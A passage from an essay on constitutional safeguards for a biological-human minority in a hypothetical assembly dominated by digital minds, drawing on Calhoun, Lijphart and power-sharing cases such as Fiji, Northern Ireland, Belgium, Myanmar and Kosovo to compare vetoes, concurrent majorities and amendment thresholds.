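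The numerical balance ended in 1850, when Congress admitted California as the sixteenth free state with no slave state to match it. Weingast nevertheless thinks the compromise of that year preserved the rule, perhaps because it let settlers in New Mexico and Utah decide about slavery and so left room for more slave states. In his account, the rule failed later in the decade. Immigration had made the North even larger, and the rising price of slaves made slavery unprofitable in the West. Democratic leaders failed to bring in Kansas as a slave state, and the admission of Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859 left eighteen free states and fifteen slave states.

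Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading. *When Democracy Breaks* notes that the Republicans had repeatedly declared they would not interfere with it in the states where it already existed. In Weingast's reading, slaveholders had lost a guarantee and received a promise that Lincoln could not bind the next president to keep. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded. The balance rule is one of several explanations for these events, and it does little to explain Oregon's admission, since no slave state was waiting to join at the time.

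The South's veto failed because Congress could add members to the chamber by admitting new states. A house elected only by humans has a similar weakness if the assembly can decide by ordinary law who counts as human. Emulations might have a reasonable claim to be included. If the assembly accepted that claim, it could add 100 million of them to the human electoral roll, and the ten million biological humans would be a minority in their own chamber. The chamber would therefore need a veto over changes to the definition of a human voter.

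This history also shows that a veto can protect a minority's power over others. The minority of voters that held the veto used it to keep almost four million people enslaved, none of whom could vote. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, based a general theory of minority rights on that minority's position. A human chamber could similarly block laws against owning, deleting or mistreating digital minds. A veto limited to listed subjects would reduce that danger, provided the list covered what humans need to live and excluded control over others.

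### Fiji's chiefs and the land laws

When Fiji became independent in 1970, indigenous Fijians owned more than four fifths of the land, but the other communities together outnumbered them. The largest was the Indian community, mostly descended from laborers the British had brought to the islands. The Great Council of Chiefs, an indigenous assembly that the first colonial governor had created, named eight of the 22 senators. According to Norton's *The changing role of the Great Council of Chiefs*, Indian leaders proposed giving these senators a limited veto as a concession to indigenous claims.

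A bill to alter any of nine listed laws needed the votes of three quarters of all members in each house. If the bill affected Fijian land, customs or customary rights, it also needed the votes of six of the chiefs' eight senators, so any three of them could block it. The same six votes were legally required to change the veto itself or remove the chiefs' seats.

The chiefs sometimes compromised. Norton recounts that in 1976 Fijian political leaders persuaded the Council to accept a land reform that mainly helped tenants, many of them Indian cane farmers. Such agreements often followed angry debate, and they depended on high-ranking chiefs who also led the governing Alliance Party. A human chamber might likewise need leaders whom its members trust enough to accept a compromise they recommend.

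The tenancy law later lost much of its effect without being repealed, as its leases began to run out in 1997. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that more than 4,000 had expired and that landowners were refusing to extend them under the existing law. Another RNZ report put the number above 5,000, with about 80% not renewed. The chairman of the Great Council urged owners to renew leases on land they did not need. There is no clear evidence that the chiefs' senators used their veto to block a remedy. The case does show that even a heavily entrenched law may be worth little to people once their protection under it expires.

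In April 1987 a coalition backed mainly by Indian voters won 28 of the 52 seats in the lower house and ended the Alliance Party's unbroken rule since independence. Ghai (1990), in *A Coup by Another Name?*, records that the new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, gave the ministries of land and Fijian affairs to indigenous Fijians. The government was eleven votes short of the 39 it needed in the lower house to alter the land laws, and the chiefs' senators could still have vetoed any change. A month after the election, Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew the government anyway, saying at first that he meant to stop Indians from ever winning control of it again. He led a second coup in September and revoked the constitution on October 1.

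The preamble to the 1990 constitution, reproduced by Refworld, attributes these events to a widespread belief that the 1970 constitution did not adequately protect indigenous interests. The coup's supporters had an obvious motive to put it that way. Norton's account suggests that many of them wanted more than a veto could provide. In 1982 the chiefs had almost unanimously supported a demand for permanent Fijian control of the government. The veto protected the land laws but could not keep the Alliance Party in office. Humans who expected a chamber to preserve their rule, and not just their basic interests, would be disappointed in the same way. The disappointment was so dangerous in Fiji because the army came largely from the protected group, and humans might have no such army.

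The 1990 constitution gave the chiefs 24 of 34 senators and extended their veto to any bill that "affects" Fijian land, customs or customary rights. Fiji's constitutional review commission found this too broad. In *The Constitution as Supreme Law*, a chapter of its report, Reeves, Vakatora and Lal (1996) pointed out that a general tax law could affect land indirectly, and that a defendant might then argue that the law was invalid because the chiefs' senators had never approved it. The commission wanted the attorney general to certify which bills needed the chiefs' consent, with no appeal to the courts once a law was in force. This would have removed the uncertainty, but it relied on a member of the government to identify the bills that the government might least want to submit. The commission expected the chiefs' council and indigenous legislators to notice any omission before a bill became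 law.

The constitution of 1997 cut the chiefs' share to 14 of 32 senators, with the Council's agreement. In December 2006 the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew an elected government that most indigenous voters had supported. The Council refused to recognize his authority, and he forbade it to meet without his permission. His regime abolished the Council in 2012, and the constitution of 2013 left Fiji with a single chamber. An army that was mainly indigenous Fijian had ended the veto without the consent of its holders, who alone could lawfully repeal it.

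Fiji restored the Council in 2023 and may restore the Senate. Fiji Sun's *Constitution Review 2026* (2026) reported in October that parliament was considering a bill to replace most of the 2013 constitution. The bill provides for a Senate of 23 members and a lower house of 55 (Naimatau, 2026, *How the Constitution Bill would reshape Parliament*). The chiefs would have a significant role in the Senate's composition (Rabonu, 2026, *Bose Levu Vakaturaga role entrenched in Constitution…*), but its main task would be to review bills from the lower house.

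## How do concurrent majorities and mutual vetoes work?

A concurrent majority rule could give humans the same veto within the existing assembly that a human chamber would, without the need for separate members, elections and staff. In an assembly of 80 digital and 20 human members, a bill to ration electricity would fail unless most of the human members voted for it, even if all 80 digital members did. If digital members can also block bills that human members support, the arrangement is a mutual veto.

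### Calhoun's argument

John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator, wrote the classic defense of the concurrent majority in *A Disquisition on Government* (available in the Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*), which he completed shortly before his death in 1850. He begins by claiming that people feel what happens to themselves more intensely than what happens to others, so whoever governs will tend to use power for private benefit. He argues that elections make rulers answer to the voters but only pass the temptation on to the majority, which has the same motives as a king.

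Calhoun's main example is public money. Even if everyone pays the same rate of tax, the government spends more on some people than on others, which divides the country into net payers and net receivers. The receivers gain from every tax increase and the payers lose. If the receivers are also the majority, nothing in the voting system stops them from raising taxes.

He did not think a written constitution would stop them either. The party in power does not need the limits and interprets them loosely, while the weaker party interprets them strictly but cannot enforce its view. Dividing government into separate branches fails for the same reason if one majority controls them all.

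Calhoun's remedy depends on a distinction between two kinds of majority. A numerical majority is a majority of the whole community, counted as one unit. A concurrent majority requires the consent of every major "interest", each deciding by its own majority. Each interest therefore has a "negative", or power to block the others. Calhoun holds that this power makes a government constitutional, and that a government without it is absolute, however many people vote.

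He expected the power to block to produce agreement, because the alternative would be a government that did nothing. No group could use the government at another's expense, so only measures that benefited everyone could pass. Groups would also choose leaders their rivals trusted, since those leaders would need the rivals' consent, and ambitious politicians would therefore compete to be conciliatory.

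Calhoun called the objection that mutual vetoes cause deadlock "plausible", and he conceded that people who disagree seldom settle when nothing is urgent. But when something must be done and everyone has to consent, he wrote, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise". His example was the jury. Twelve people picked without regard to their opinions must all agree, often on evidence that divides experienced judges, and they rarely fail. He thought they succeed because they know from the start that they must agree, and so they listen to one another. He expected the groups in a government to feel more pressure than a jury does, since their failure would bring anarchy.

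Juries differ from legislatures in two ways that weaken the comparison. Courts try to exclude jurors who have a stake in the verdict, whereas legislators represent people with a stake in every law. If a jury cannot agree, the judge can discharge it and another jury can hear the case, but a country has no second legislature to take over when the first is deadlocked.

For Calhoun's argument to work, both groups must also need a decision. It works best when going without one hurts them about equally, which will seldom be the case. Falling wages would hurt humans, while digital minds might lose nothing by waiting. If an old law keeps data centers from getting enough electricity, digital minds would be the ones under pressure to reach an agreement.

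Calhoun also cited Poland, where any member of the Diet, or parliament, could veto a bill and, with it, everything else the session had passed. He thought Poland's long survival proved that even this extreme version could work, and he blamed its fall on neighboring states that manipulated the election of its kings. But in the eighteenth century foreign powers also bribed members of the Diet to break up its sessions. Vetoes, like votes, can be bought. In the example, one digital party might pay ten human members to block a rival party's bill, which would do nothing for human voters.

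### Whom the rule protected

Calhoun was defending slaveholders. He told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a good – a great good", and in the *Disquisition* he denied that people are born free and equal. In Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021), the political scientist James Read accepts that protecting slaveholders' interests was Calhoun's main motive. But he thinks the analysis can be partly separated from that motive, and can help explain any society in which religion, language or ethnicity divides a lasting majority from a lasting minority. He adds that anyone who borrows the analysis should ask why Calhoun counted slaveholders as a minority in need of protection but not the people they enslaved.

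Majorities can exploit minorities, and Calhoun's bad motive for saying so does not make it false. But his motive does expose a gap in his rule, which requires the consent of every interest and has no test for which groups count as interests. More than half the people of South Carolina were enslaved in 1850, and Calhoun could give their owners a veto and the enslaved people nothing without contradicting his theory. Humans could take advantage of the same gap by holding a veto in a country where some digital minds had no vote.

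Read also thinks Calhoun's remedy would not have worked. Calhoun dreaded secession and believed that giving each section a veto would make it unnecessary. The Civil War is only weak evidence against him, because the United States never adopted his rule and the South's veto in the Senate was imperfect.

### Lijphart's mutual veto and a group of 1%

Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist, arrived at a similar device in the late 1960s by asking why some deeply divided countries had stayed peaceful and democratic. His first case was the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and secular groups had separate schools, newspapers and parties. He called this kind of system consociational democracy, and it has four elements. Leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group runs its own affairs as far as possible, the groups share public jobs and money in proportion to their size,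 and they have a mutual veto. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, defines the mutual veto as a rule that no important decision can go against the expressed opposition of one group.

Unlike Calhoun, Lijphart treated the veto as a secondary part of a larger system and expected groups to use it sparingly. Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, lists Lijphart's three reasons. A group that vetoes too freely invites others to veto its proposals. A group that knows it has a veto feels secure and has less need to use it. And leaders want to avoid deadlock. Herenda, who compared the vetoes in Belgium, Bosnia and Northern Ireland, concludes that Lijphart underestimated the dangers. Lijphart's reasons come from countries where each group was large, and each reason applies differently when one group is 1% of the population.

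Fear of retaliation would restrain humans only if the digital majority were already in the habit of passing laws they want. The majority does not need a veto to retaliate, because it can defeat any human bill by voting against it. But if it never passes the laws humans want, human members have nothing to lose by blocking everything.

The veto would make humans feel secure only if they were confident it would last, and that confidence would erode as digital citizens copied themselves. If copying reduced humans from 1% of the voters to 0.1%, they would still have 20 seats, and each human vote would count about 250 times as much as a digital one. Digital citizens would find the arrangement harder to accept every year. Human leaders who expected to lose the veto soon might use it while they could.

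The wish to avoid deadlock weakens the most. Suppose humans are 1% of the population and block a bill that would benefit every citizen equally. They would bear only 1% of the loss, so a leader who cared only about humans could gain by holding up the bill for any concession worth more than 1% of its total value. In a country of two equal groups, the concession would have to be worth more than half. Some deadlocks would hurt humans more, for instance if failure to pass a budget closed hospitals that only they use. But on ordinary bills, a tiny group has the strongest incentive to obstruct, and its main reason for restraint would be fear that the majority might abolish the veto.

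Lijphart's own theory predicts some of this trouble. In *De pacificatietheorie en haar critici*, a Dutch version of a chapter from his book on South Africa, Lijphart (1987) lists conditions that favor power sharing, including rough social and economic equality between the groups and no group having a majority. A country that is 99% digital fails the second condition unless digital minds divide into several groups, and it may well fail the first.

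### Three working formulas

Northern Ireland, Belgium and North Macedonia all require separate consent from a minority for some decisions, but they calculate it differently.

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Certain decisions, including the budget, always need cross-community support, and 30 of the 90 members can demand it on other matters through a "petition of concern". A proposal can obtain that support through either parallel consent or a weighted majority. Parallel consent requires a majority of all votes cast, a majority of unionist votes and a majority of nationalist votes. A weighted majority requires at least 60% of all votes cast and at least 40% of the votes in each of those two designations.

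Thirty members are a third of the Assembly, so the humans in the example, with 20 seats out of 100, could not start such a petition alone. Any trigger they could use alone would have to depend on a share of the group's own members, as it does in Belgium.

Members of the Belgian parliament belong to a Dutch or a French language group. The French group is smaller, with about 60 of the 150 seats in the lower house. Laws on the most sensitive matters, such as the boundaries of the language areas and the powers of the regions, need a special majority. More than half the members of each group must be present, more than half the votes in each group must be in favor, and at least two thirds of all votes across the two groups must be in favor.

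For most other bills, Belgium has the "alarm bell". If three quarters of a language group sign a motion declaring that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet, which has 30 days to respond. The constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, and they customarily decide by consensus. According to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), a government that failed to find a solution would almost certainly have to resign.

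Groups have rarely used the alarm bell. French-speaking members did so in 1985, over higher education in the province of Limburg, and in 2010, over a plan to split the electoral district around Brussels. Such rare use is consistent with Lijphart's expectation of restraint, but it could also mean that parties settle disputes earlier, inside a cabinet where both groups have to agree, or use other procedures.

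Legally, the bell is only a suspensive veto. Its force comes from the equally divided cabinet and the risk that the government will collapse. If the invented country copied the bell without an equally divided cabinet, humans could delay a bill by only 30 days. Digital ministers could then reject the complaint and let the assembly pass the bill by 80 votes to 20.

North Macedonia adopted its double majority in 2001, after an armed conflict between Albanian rebels and the state. Laws that directly affect culture, language, education and certain other subjects need a majority of all the members of parliament attending, and a majority of those attending who belong to communities other than the Macedonian majority. When members disagree about whether the rule covers a bill, the question goes to a committee of seven Macedonian members, seven Albanian members and five from smaller communities, so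 the Macedonians cannot settle it alone.

Unlike the other two systems, this one gives the majority community no separate veto. The difference mattered in 2018, when a coalition of Albanian parties and one of the two main Macedonian parties passed a law extending the official use of Albanian. The other main Macedonian party opposed it and the president refused to sign it, but the law took effect the next year.

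### What each formula would give humans

The table assumes that all 100 members of the invented assembly vote. The second column shows how many human votes the electricity law would need if all 80 digital members supported it. The fourth shows how many digital votes a law would need if all 20 human members supported it, such as an income payment. The last gives the human Shapley–Shubik index when the humans form one bloc and the digital members split into two parties of 40.

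| Rule | Human votes needed by a united digital side | Human votes that can block | Digital votes needed by united humans | Human index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | 11 | 10 | 41 | 1/3 |
| Weighted majority, 60% and 40% | 8 | 13 | 40 | 2/3 |
| Belgian special majority | 11 | 10 | 47 | 1/3 |
| North Macedonian double majority | 11 | 10 | 31 | 2/3 |

A truly mutual veto halves humans' power when the digital side is divided. Under the North Macedonian rule, the 20 humans and party A's 40 members can pass a law together by 60 votes to 40. Under parallel consent they cannot, because 40 is not a majority of the 80 digital members. They need party B as well, so each of the three blocs has an index of one third. Digital members hardly need a veto of their own, since they can already defeat any bill when united.

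Digital minds would still have a fair complaint about the one-sided rule. If 31 digital members joined all the humans, they could impose a law on the other 49, even one that affected only digital minds, and the deciding votes would have come from the representatives of 1% of the voters. A country could address this by applying the one-sided rule only to subjects that affect humans directly, as North Macedonia does for its minorities, and letting only digital members vote on purely digital matters.

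Compared with parallel consent, the weighted majority helps the digital side more than the human side. A proposal backed by all the human members needs one fewer of the 80 digital votes, while a proposal backed by the digital members needs three fewer of the 20 human votes. A law could pass even if 12 of the 20 human members opposed it, and the government could still say that both groups had consented. Northern Ireland accepts either formula, so a proposal only has to satisfy the easier one.

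A wealthy majority would have to win over very few people. Eleven human members could sign away the interests of ten million people under parallel consent, and eight could under the weighted majority's 40% rule. If five human members already supported the electricity law out of conviction, a digital party would need to persuade or bribe only six more, or three more under the 40% rule. If humans had only the one seat that strict proportion would give them, one person would hold their whole veto. Reserved seats therefore do more under a concurrent majority than under simple majority rule, because spreading the veto across more members makes it harder to buy, even though it doesn't make the veto stronger.

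The alarm bell would be even easier to block. It would need signatures from three quarters of the 20 human members, which is 15, so it would fail if six refused to sign.

Attendance also matters. Northern Ireland counts only the members who vote, so every two humans who stay away reduce the votes needed for a group majority by one. If a digital majority called a vote at short notice and only five humans took part, three could consent for the whole group, or two under the 40% rule. Belgium requires most of each group to be present, which is a useful defense because at least 11 humans would have to attend. For the most serious bills, a referendum requiring the consent of a majority of human voters would be a stronger defense, because five million voters are harder to bribe than 11 legislators, though they might not be harder to persuade.

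Another way to get around a group veto is to change who belongs to the group. In November 2001 David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, stood for re-election as Northern Ireland's first minister, a post that then required parallel consent. About 70% of the members supported him, including every nationalist who voted and slightly fewer than half the unionists. That would have met the weighted-majority requirement, but he fell short of parallel consent because two members of his own party voted against him. Days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, changed their designation to unionist, and he won.

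The Alliance members were trying to save a peace agreement, and many people welcomed what they did. Digital parties could use the same method for worse ends. If members could designate themselves as human, 21 digital members could join the human group and outvote the 20 already in it. Under the 40% rule, 14 would be enough to give the group's consent.

### Barry, Horowitz and the defenders of power sharing

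The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that Lijphart's power-sharing model would work in ethnic conflicts, where it was needed most. As Butenschøn summarizes the argument, religious groups and social classes can bargain because they disagree about how to run a country they share. Ethnic groups may disagree about whether it should be one country at all, which leaves much less to negotiate. Barry added that religious and class groups exist through organizations whose leaders can hold their followers to a deal, while members of an ethnic group can riot without being organized.

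Lijphart replies that ethnic groups organize too, and that a group of any kind is likely to question the unity of the state only if it is concentrated in one area. He cites Belgium, Switzerland and Malaysia as ethnically divided countries where power sharing has worked. He concedes that it failed in Cyprus and claims only that it has a better chance than majority rule.

Barry and Lijphart also disagree about causes. Barry thought prosperity might explain the peace in Switzerland and Austria. Lijphart answers that tension between language groups rose in Belgium and Canada as both countries grew richer. His answer weakens the rival explanation but doesn't prove his own, because comparing a few countries that differ in many ways cannot isolate the effect of a veto.

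Humans and digital minds could fall on either side of Barry's line. They might share cities and power grids and argue about prices, a kind of dispute that people can settle by bargaining. But digital minds could run on hardware almost anywhere, so separation might be easier for them than for any ethnic group. If most of them wanted to leave, a human veto over ordinary laws would give them another reason to go.

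Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who has studied ethnic conflict in Asia and Africa, objects to the incentives that vetoes create. If a group can block only what threatens its vital interests, its politicians have a reason to call more things vital. He also argues that power sharing rewards hardliners, because a moderate who faces only voters from the same group may lose to a rival who promises to concede nothing. In the example, a candidate for a human seat might promise to block every bill until the household payment doubled. A candidate who preferred to negotiate could look weak to human voters, and no digital voters could make up for the lost support.

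Horowitz would change the electoral system so that candidates need support from outside their own group, for example as second choices for voters in other groups. If humans were 1% of voters, this would have the same flaw as a joint electorate, because digital voters would decide which human candidates won.

John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who have defended power sharing in Northern Ireland, dispute the claim about hardliners. O'Leary and two colleagues noted that the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals after the 1998 peace agreement while softening their own positions. Voters seemed to want the toughest negotiator inside a shared government, and by 2007 the two parties were governing together. A veto therefore does not have to make parties ever more extreme. The example is less reassuring for an outnumbered humanity, because the British and Irish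 governments pushed both parties to cooperate, and a human minority might have no outside power to push its leaders or the majority's.

Another objection is that vetoes for named groups treat people's identities as fixed. Rupert Taylor accused Lijphart of treating South Africa's ethnic divisions as primordial, and Lijphart addressed this charge in *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism*. He usually proposes letting groups define themselves. With proportional representation, any set of voters large enough to win seats can act as a group, whatever its members have in common. McGarry and O'Leary also prefer such flexible arrangements. They have criticized Northern Ireland's designations for giving unionist and nationalist votes more weight than others. Alliance won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022, but its members' votes count only toward the overall total because they belong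 to neither designation.

A high numerical threshold can protect minorities without naming them. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, note that a well-designed threshold could protect everyone's interests and respect political equality better than a veto for named groups. But this does not work for a group of 1%. If humans won only their proportional one seat in 100, they could block a measure only if passing it required all 100 votes, which would give every other member a veto too, as in Poland. With 20 reserved seats, humans could block measures under a threshold of 81, but the constitution would still have to name them to reserve the seats.

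### Which kinds of mind would get a veto?

If humans deserve a veto because others can always outvote them, other small groups can make the same argument. Ross Lence, the editor of the Online Library of Liberty volume, asks who would decide, under Calhoun's theory, which groups are significant enough to have a veto. Calhoun thought that consulting "a few great and prominent interests" would be enough, because a majority that had to include them all would leave too few people to be worth plundering. Those few people would still have no veto, and a group that makes up 1% of the population might well be among them.

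Many groups of digital minds could claim a veto. Emulated humans might fear that cheaper AI systwould take their work, as biological humans do. Slow minds might want protection from fast ones. A mind that exists as a single copy could be outvoted forever by one with a million copies. Minds that people have switched off and stored might have the strongest case, since they cannot vote while the others decide whether to restart them.

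Every additional veto makes agreement less likely. Suppose each group has a 90% chance of accepting a typical bill, independently of the others. Two groups would both accept it 81% of the time, five groups 59%, ten 35% and twenty 12%. Real groups do not decide independently, and sponsors would adjust their bills to win consent, so the true figures could be higher. But ethnic groups are few and slow to form, whereas a company could design a new kind of digital mind to claim a veto for it.

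North Macedonia counts all its minorities together so that each one doesn't get its own veto. Albanians are by far the largest minority and can usually supply the second majority themselves, so Turks, Roma and Serbs have little power to block anything alone. Biological humans might be in the same position as the Roma. If emulated humans held 25 of the 80 digital seats and joined the 20 biological humans in one minority group, a majority of that group would be 23, so the emulations could give the group's consent to the electricity law without any votes from biological humans.

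A veto for humans alone would avoid both problems but would need a better justification than humans being outnumbered. One possible justification is that biological humans need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures, cannot be restored from a backup, and would suffer irreversible harm from mistakes that a digital mind could survive. This would justify a veto only over laws that affect those needs, and the same reasoning would apply to any digital mind without a backup.

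Ten million humans would have subgroups too, including rich people, poor people and owners of shares in data centers. Calhoun assumed that the members of one interest all want the same thing from the government, so they can trust their majority to speak for the rest. But eleven human members could accept higher electricity prices in return for a tax cut that helped only wealthier humans, and the other nine could not veto the deal.

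## Does a blocking minority on constitutional change protect more at less cost?

A veto over ordinary laws makes the digital majority seek human consent for each one. A country could instead write what humans most need into its constitution, let the majority pass other laws without human consent, and let humans block only amendments. Suppose the constitution of the invented country guarantees every human household enough electricity for heating, light and cooking. The rationing bill could still pass by 80 votes to 20, but a court could strike it down, and the digital parties would then have to amend the constitution.

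*The Entrenchment of Democracy* (Ginsburg, Huq and Khaitan) describes constitutions as durable "rules about rules" that leave citizens free to make and remake ordinary policy. If that division worked here, humans' essential interests would be protected without humans needing a say in every budget, and digital citizens could govern themselves without waiting for slower human legislators.

### How many seats can block an amendment?

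Suppose an amendment needs a share *q* of all seats and a minority holds a share *s*. The minority can block the amendment if everyone else's share, 1 − *s*, is less than *q*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than 1 − *q*.

Under a two-thirds rule, an amendment needs 67 of the 100 votes in the invented assembly. The 80 digital members can pass one without human votes, and humans would need 34 seats to block it.

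| Share of all seats an amendment needs | Votes needed | Seats needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 |
| More than three quarters | 76 | 25 |
| Four fifths | 80 | 21 |
| More than four fifths | 81 | 20 |

Twenty human seats out of 100 can block an amendment if it needs more than four fifths of the seats, but not if exactly four fifths is enough. The threshold should also be a share of all seats, so that an absent member counts as a vote against. If amendments needed 81% of votes cast, the digital side could win with 80 votes out of 98 when two human members were absent.

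Even with the right wording, this block is fragile. When an amendment needs 81 votes, the digital parties have to win over only one human member, compared with 11 under parallel consent. Raising the threshold to 90 would require them to win over ten. But then any 11 members could block an amendment, including those of a small digital party with no special need for protection.

### Why the amendment rule must protect itself

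Suppose it takes 81 votes to change the electricity guarantee but only 67 to change the clause that sets that threshold. The 80 digital members can first lower the threshold from 81 to 51 and then repeal the guarantee, and the human members cannot lawfully stop either step. To prevent this, the amendment rule must apply to itself, so that lowering the threshold of 81 also takes 81 votes.

The rule must also cover everything its arithmetic depends on, such as the number of human seats, who may vote for them and the size of the assembly. If the threshold were 81% of all seats and the assembly could enlarge itself by ordinary law, six new digital seats would be enough to overcome the human veto. The digital side would then hold 86 of 106 seats, slightly more than 81%.

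### Myanmar's military and its quarter of the seats

The constitution that Myanmar's military drafted in 2008 avoids these mistakes. The commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members of each chamber, and an amendment needs the votes of more than three quarters of all members. The lower house has 440 seats and the upper house has 224. The military holds 166 of these seats and elected members hold 498, one short of the 499 votes an amendment needs.

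The constitution in Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2015* also requires a referendum to change its most important provisions, including the make-up of both chambers, the emergency powers and the amendment rule itself. More than half of all eligible voters must vote in favor, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

In June 2015 Myanmar's parliament voted on lowering the threshold for constitutional amendments to 70%, which elected members could have reached without the military. This could have been the first step of a two-step repeal. But the proposal itself needed more than 75%, and Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar Lawmakers Vote Down Key Charter Amendment on Military Veto* reported that it received 66.55%.

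The National League for Democracy (NLD), the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, won a landslide later that year after promising to change the constitution. In March 2020 it put 114 proposals to a vote. One would have cut the military's share of seats to 15% after the next election, then to 10% and 5% at five-year intervals. It won 404 votes, or about 62% of members (San Yamin Aung 2020, *The Untouchable Articles in Myanmar's Constitution*). Another, which would have let two thirds of the elected members amend the constitution, won 414. Only four minor changes passed, three of them to the Burmese wording for "disabled military officers".

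The NLD could still do a lot through ordinary laws. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons are British, so the party gave her a new post, state counsellor, which the constitution did not mention. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar army blocks bid to slash parliamentary power base* describes this as a way around the ban. The military's block protected its own position but did little for anyone else's rights. The NLD could have repealed laws against free speech and peaceful assembly without the military's consent, and Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Democracy's Dead End* (2020) criticized the party for keeping them and prosecuting growing numbers of journalists and activists.

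The NLD won again in November 2020. On February 1, 2021, the military arrested its leaders and seized power, using the constitution's emergency powers as legal cover. With the president in detention, a military-nominated vice president declared an emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. In such an emergency, the constitution gives the commander legislative, executive and judicial power and allows him to suspend citizens' fundamental rights. It "normally" permits two extensions of six months each, but the military kept this emergency going until July 2025.

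Min Aung Hlaing is now president of Myanmar. ABC News' *Myanmar to hold by-elections in April, including in areas where fighting persists* (2026) reports that the last general election was held in only 263 of 330 townships, after the authorities ordered the NLD to disband. Military appointees still hold a quarter of each chamber, and the military-backed party won 81% of the elected seats, according to DW. Together they have enough votes in parliament to pass any amendment, though changes to the most important provisions would also need a referendum.

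In July 2026 the president sent parliament 43 proposed amendments. EU SEE's *Junta proposes 43 constitutional amendments to systematically consolidate military power* (2026) cites leaked reports that these would double Constitutional Tribunal members' terms to ten years and let the president appoint a commander-in-chief only when the post is vacant. On November 5 parliament agreed to form a committee to study and draft the changes. The sections DVB, a Burmese news organization, listed the next day do not include the military's seats or the amendment rule.

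While elected governments ruled under the 2008 constitution, the block worked as its drafters intended, even against a party with overwhelming popular support. But the minority that held it had an army, which humans might not have. The NLD may have respected the rule partly because it feared a coup, so this case can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the threat of force.

Scholars writing on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect called it unfortunate at best to combine a political transition with a rigid constitution. A country whose digital population was growing rapidly would be in transition too. Opponents of military rule in Myanmar have given up on amending the existing constitution. Burma News International's *NUCC and NUG Finalize Zero Draft of Myanmar’s Federal Transitional Constitution* reports that they completed a first draft of a new federal constitution in July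 2026.

### Kosovo's minorities and the army

Kosovo reserves 20 of its assembly's 120 seats for minorities, ten for Serbs and ten for other communities such as Bosniaks, Turks and Roma. Under a plain two-thirds rule, blocking an amendment would take 41 members. But Balaj and Muçaj explain in *Quasi-Constitutional Amendments as a Solution for “Constitutional Changes”* that every amendment needs two thirds of all members and two thirds of those holding minority seats, which means 80 votes overall, including 14 of the 20. Any seven minority members can therefore block an amendment, so the ten Serb members can do it alone. The rule comes from the settlement plan of Martti Ahtisaari, the United Nations envoy whose proposals shaped Kosovo's independence in 2008.

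This is a concurrent majority that applies only to constitutional change. In the invented country, a similar rule would require 67 votes overall, including 14 from the 20 human members. It would be much better for humans than a threshold of 81 votes, because the digital parties would have to win over 14 humans instead of one, and no other group would gain a veto.

Kosovo's constitution created a multi-ethnic security force, at first responsible only for crisis response. The Albanian majority wanted an army. In 2014 the government proposed amendments to create one, but the assembly dissolved itself before voting. Balaj and Muçaj attribute that failure to quarrels among Albanian parties, so it is not evidence that the minority rule worked. New amendments in 2015 also never reached a vote, because the government doubted that Serb members would support the change while they were demanding an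 association of Serb-majority municipalities.

In 2017 President Hashim Thaçi proposed turning the force into an army by ordinary law, but the proposal went no further after NATO and the United States objected. The assembly tried again on December 14, 2018, and passed three laws with 106 votes in favor and one abstention. The laws gave the force a military mandate to defend Kosovo's sovereignty and territory, and created a ministry of defense. A constitutional amendment would have needed 80 votes overall, including 14 from minority members. Because the Serb members boycotted the vote, at most ten minority members could have voted in favor, which was too few for an amendment.

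Balaj and Muçaj call the laws a "quasi-constitutional amendment", the legal scholar Richard Albert's term for an ordinary law that has the effect of an amendment. They welcome the result as a way to keep the constitution up to date. It is less clear that the laws broke the constitution, which says that the force protects citizens on the basis of powers "defined by law". The government could argue that this left the details to the assembly. Nobody asked the Constitutional Court to decide, though the Serb members had just the ten votes needed to refer a new law to it.

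However the Court would have ruled, the minority had a strong veto over the text of the constitution but no say on whether the country got an army. Kosovo requires minority consent for ordinary laws on some subjects, such as language and education, but not defense. A dispute involving the reserved seats also helped deadlock the assembly in 2025.

### Small cantons and small states

Switzerland and the United States let small populations block constitutional amendments without naming any ethnic group. A Swiss amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in most of the cantons, the country's member states. Six cantons count as half a vote each, making a total of 23 votes, and an amendment fails if cantons with 11.5 votes reject it. The smallest cantons that together hold 11.5 votes contain about 17% of the population. If slightly more than half the voters in each of these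 cantons voted no and everyone else in the country voted yes, about 9% of voters would block the amendment.

Three quarters of US states must ratify a constitutional amendment, so 13 of the 50 can block it. The 13 least populous have about 4.4% of the population. Article V of the Constitution also provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming, with less than 0.2% of the population, could veto the loss of its equal vote even if every other state wanted it. But Article V does not expressly protect this clause from amendment, and some lawyers think 38 states could delete it with one amendment and then reduce Wyoming's representation with another.

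Ten million humans spread evenly across the invented country would be 1% of the voters in every district and couldn't block anything under rules based on territory. If the humans lived together in a few states, digital voters might move in by transferring to servers there.

Article V's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent is a better model, because whoever would lose the protection holds the veto, however small their share of the population. A constitution could require the consent of a majority of human voters for any change to the human seats, the electricity guarantee or this requirement itself.

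### Ways around the amendment rule

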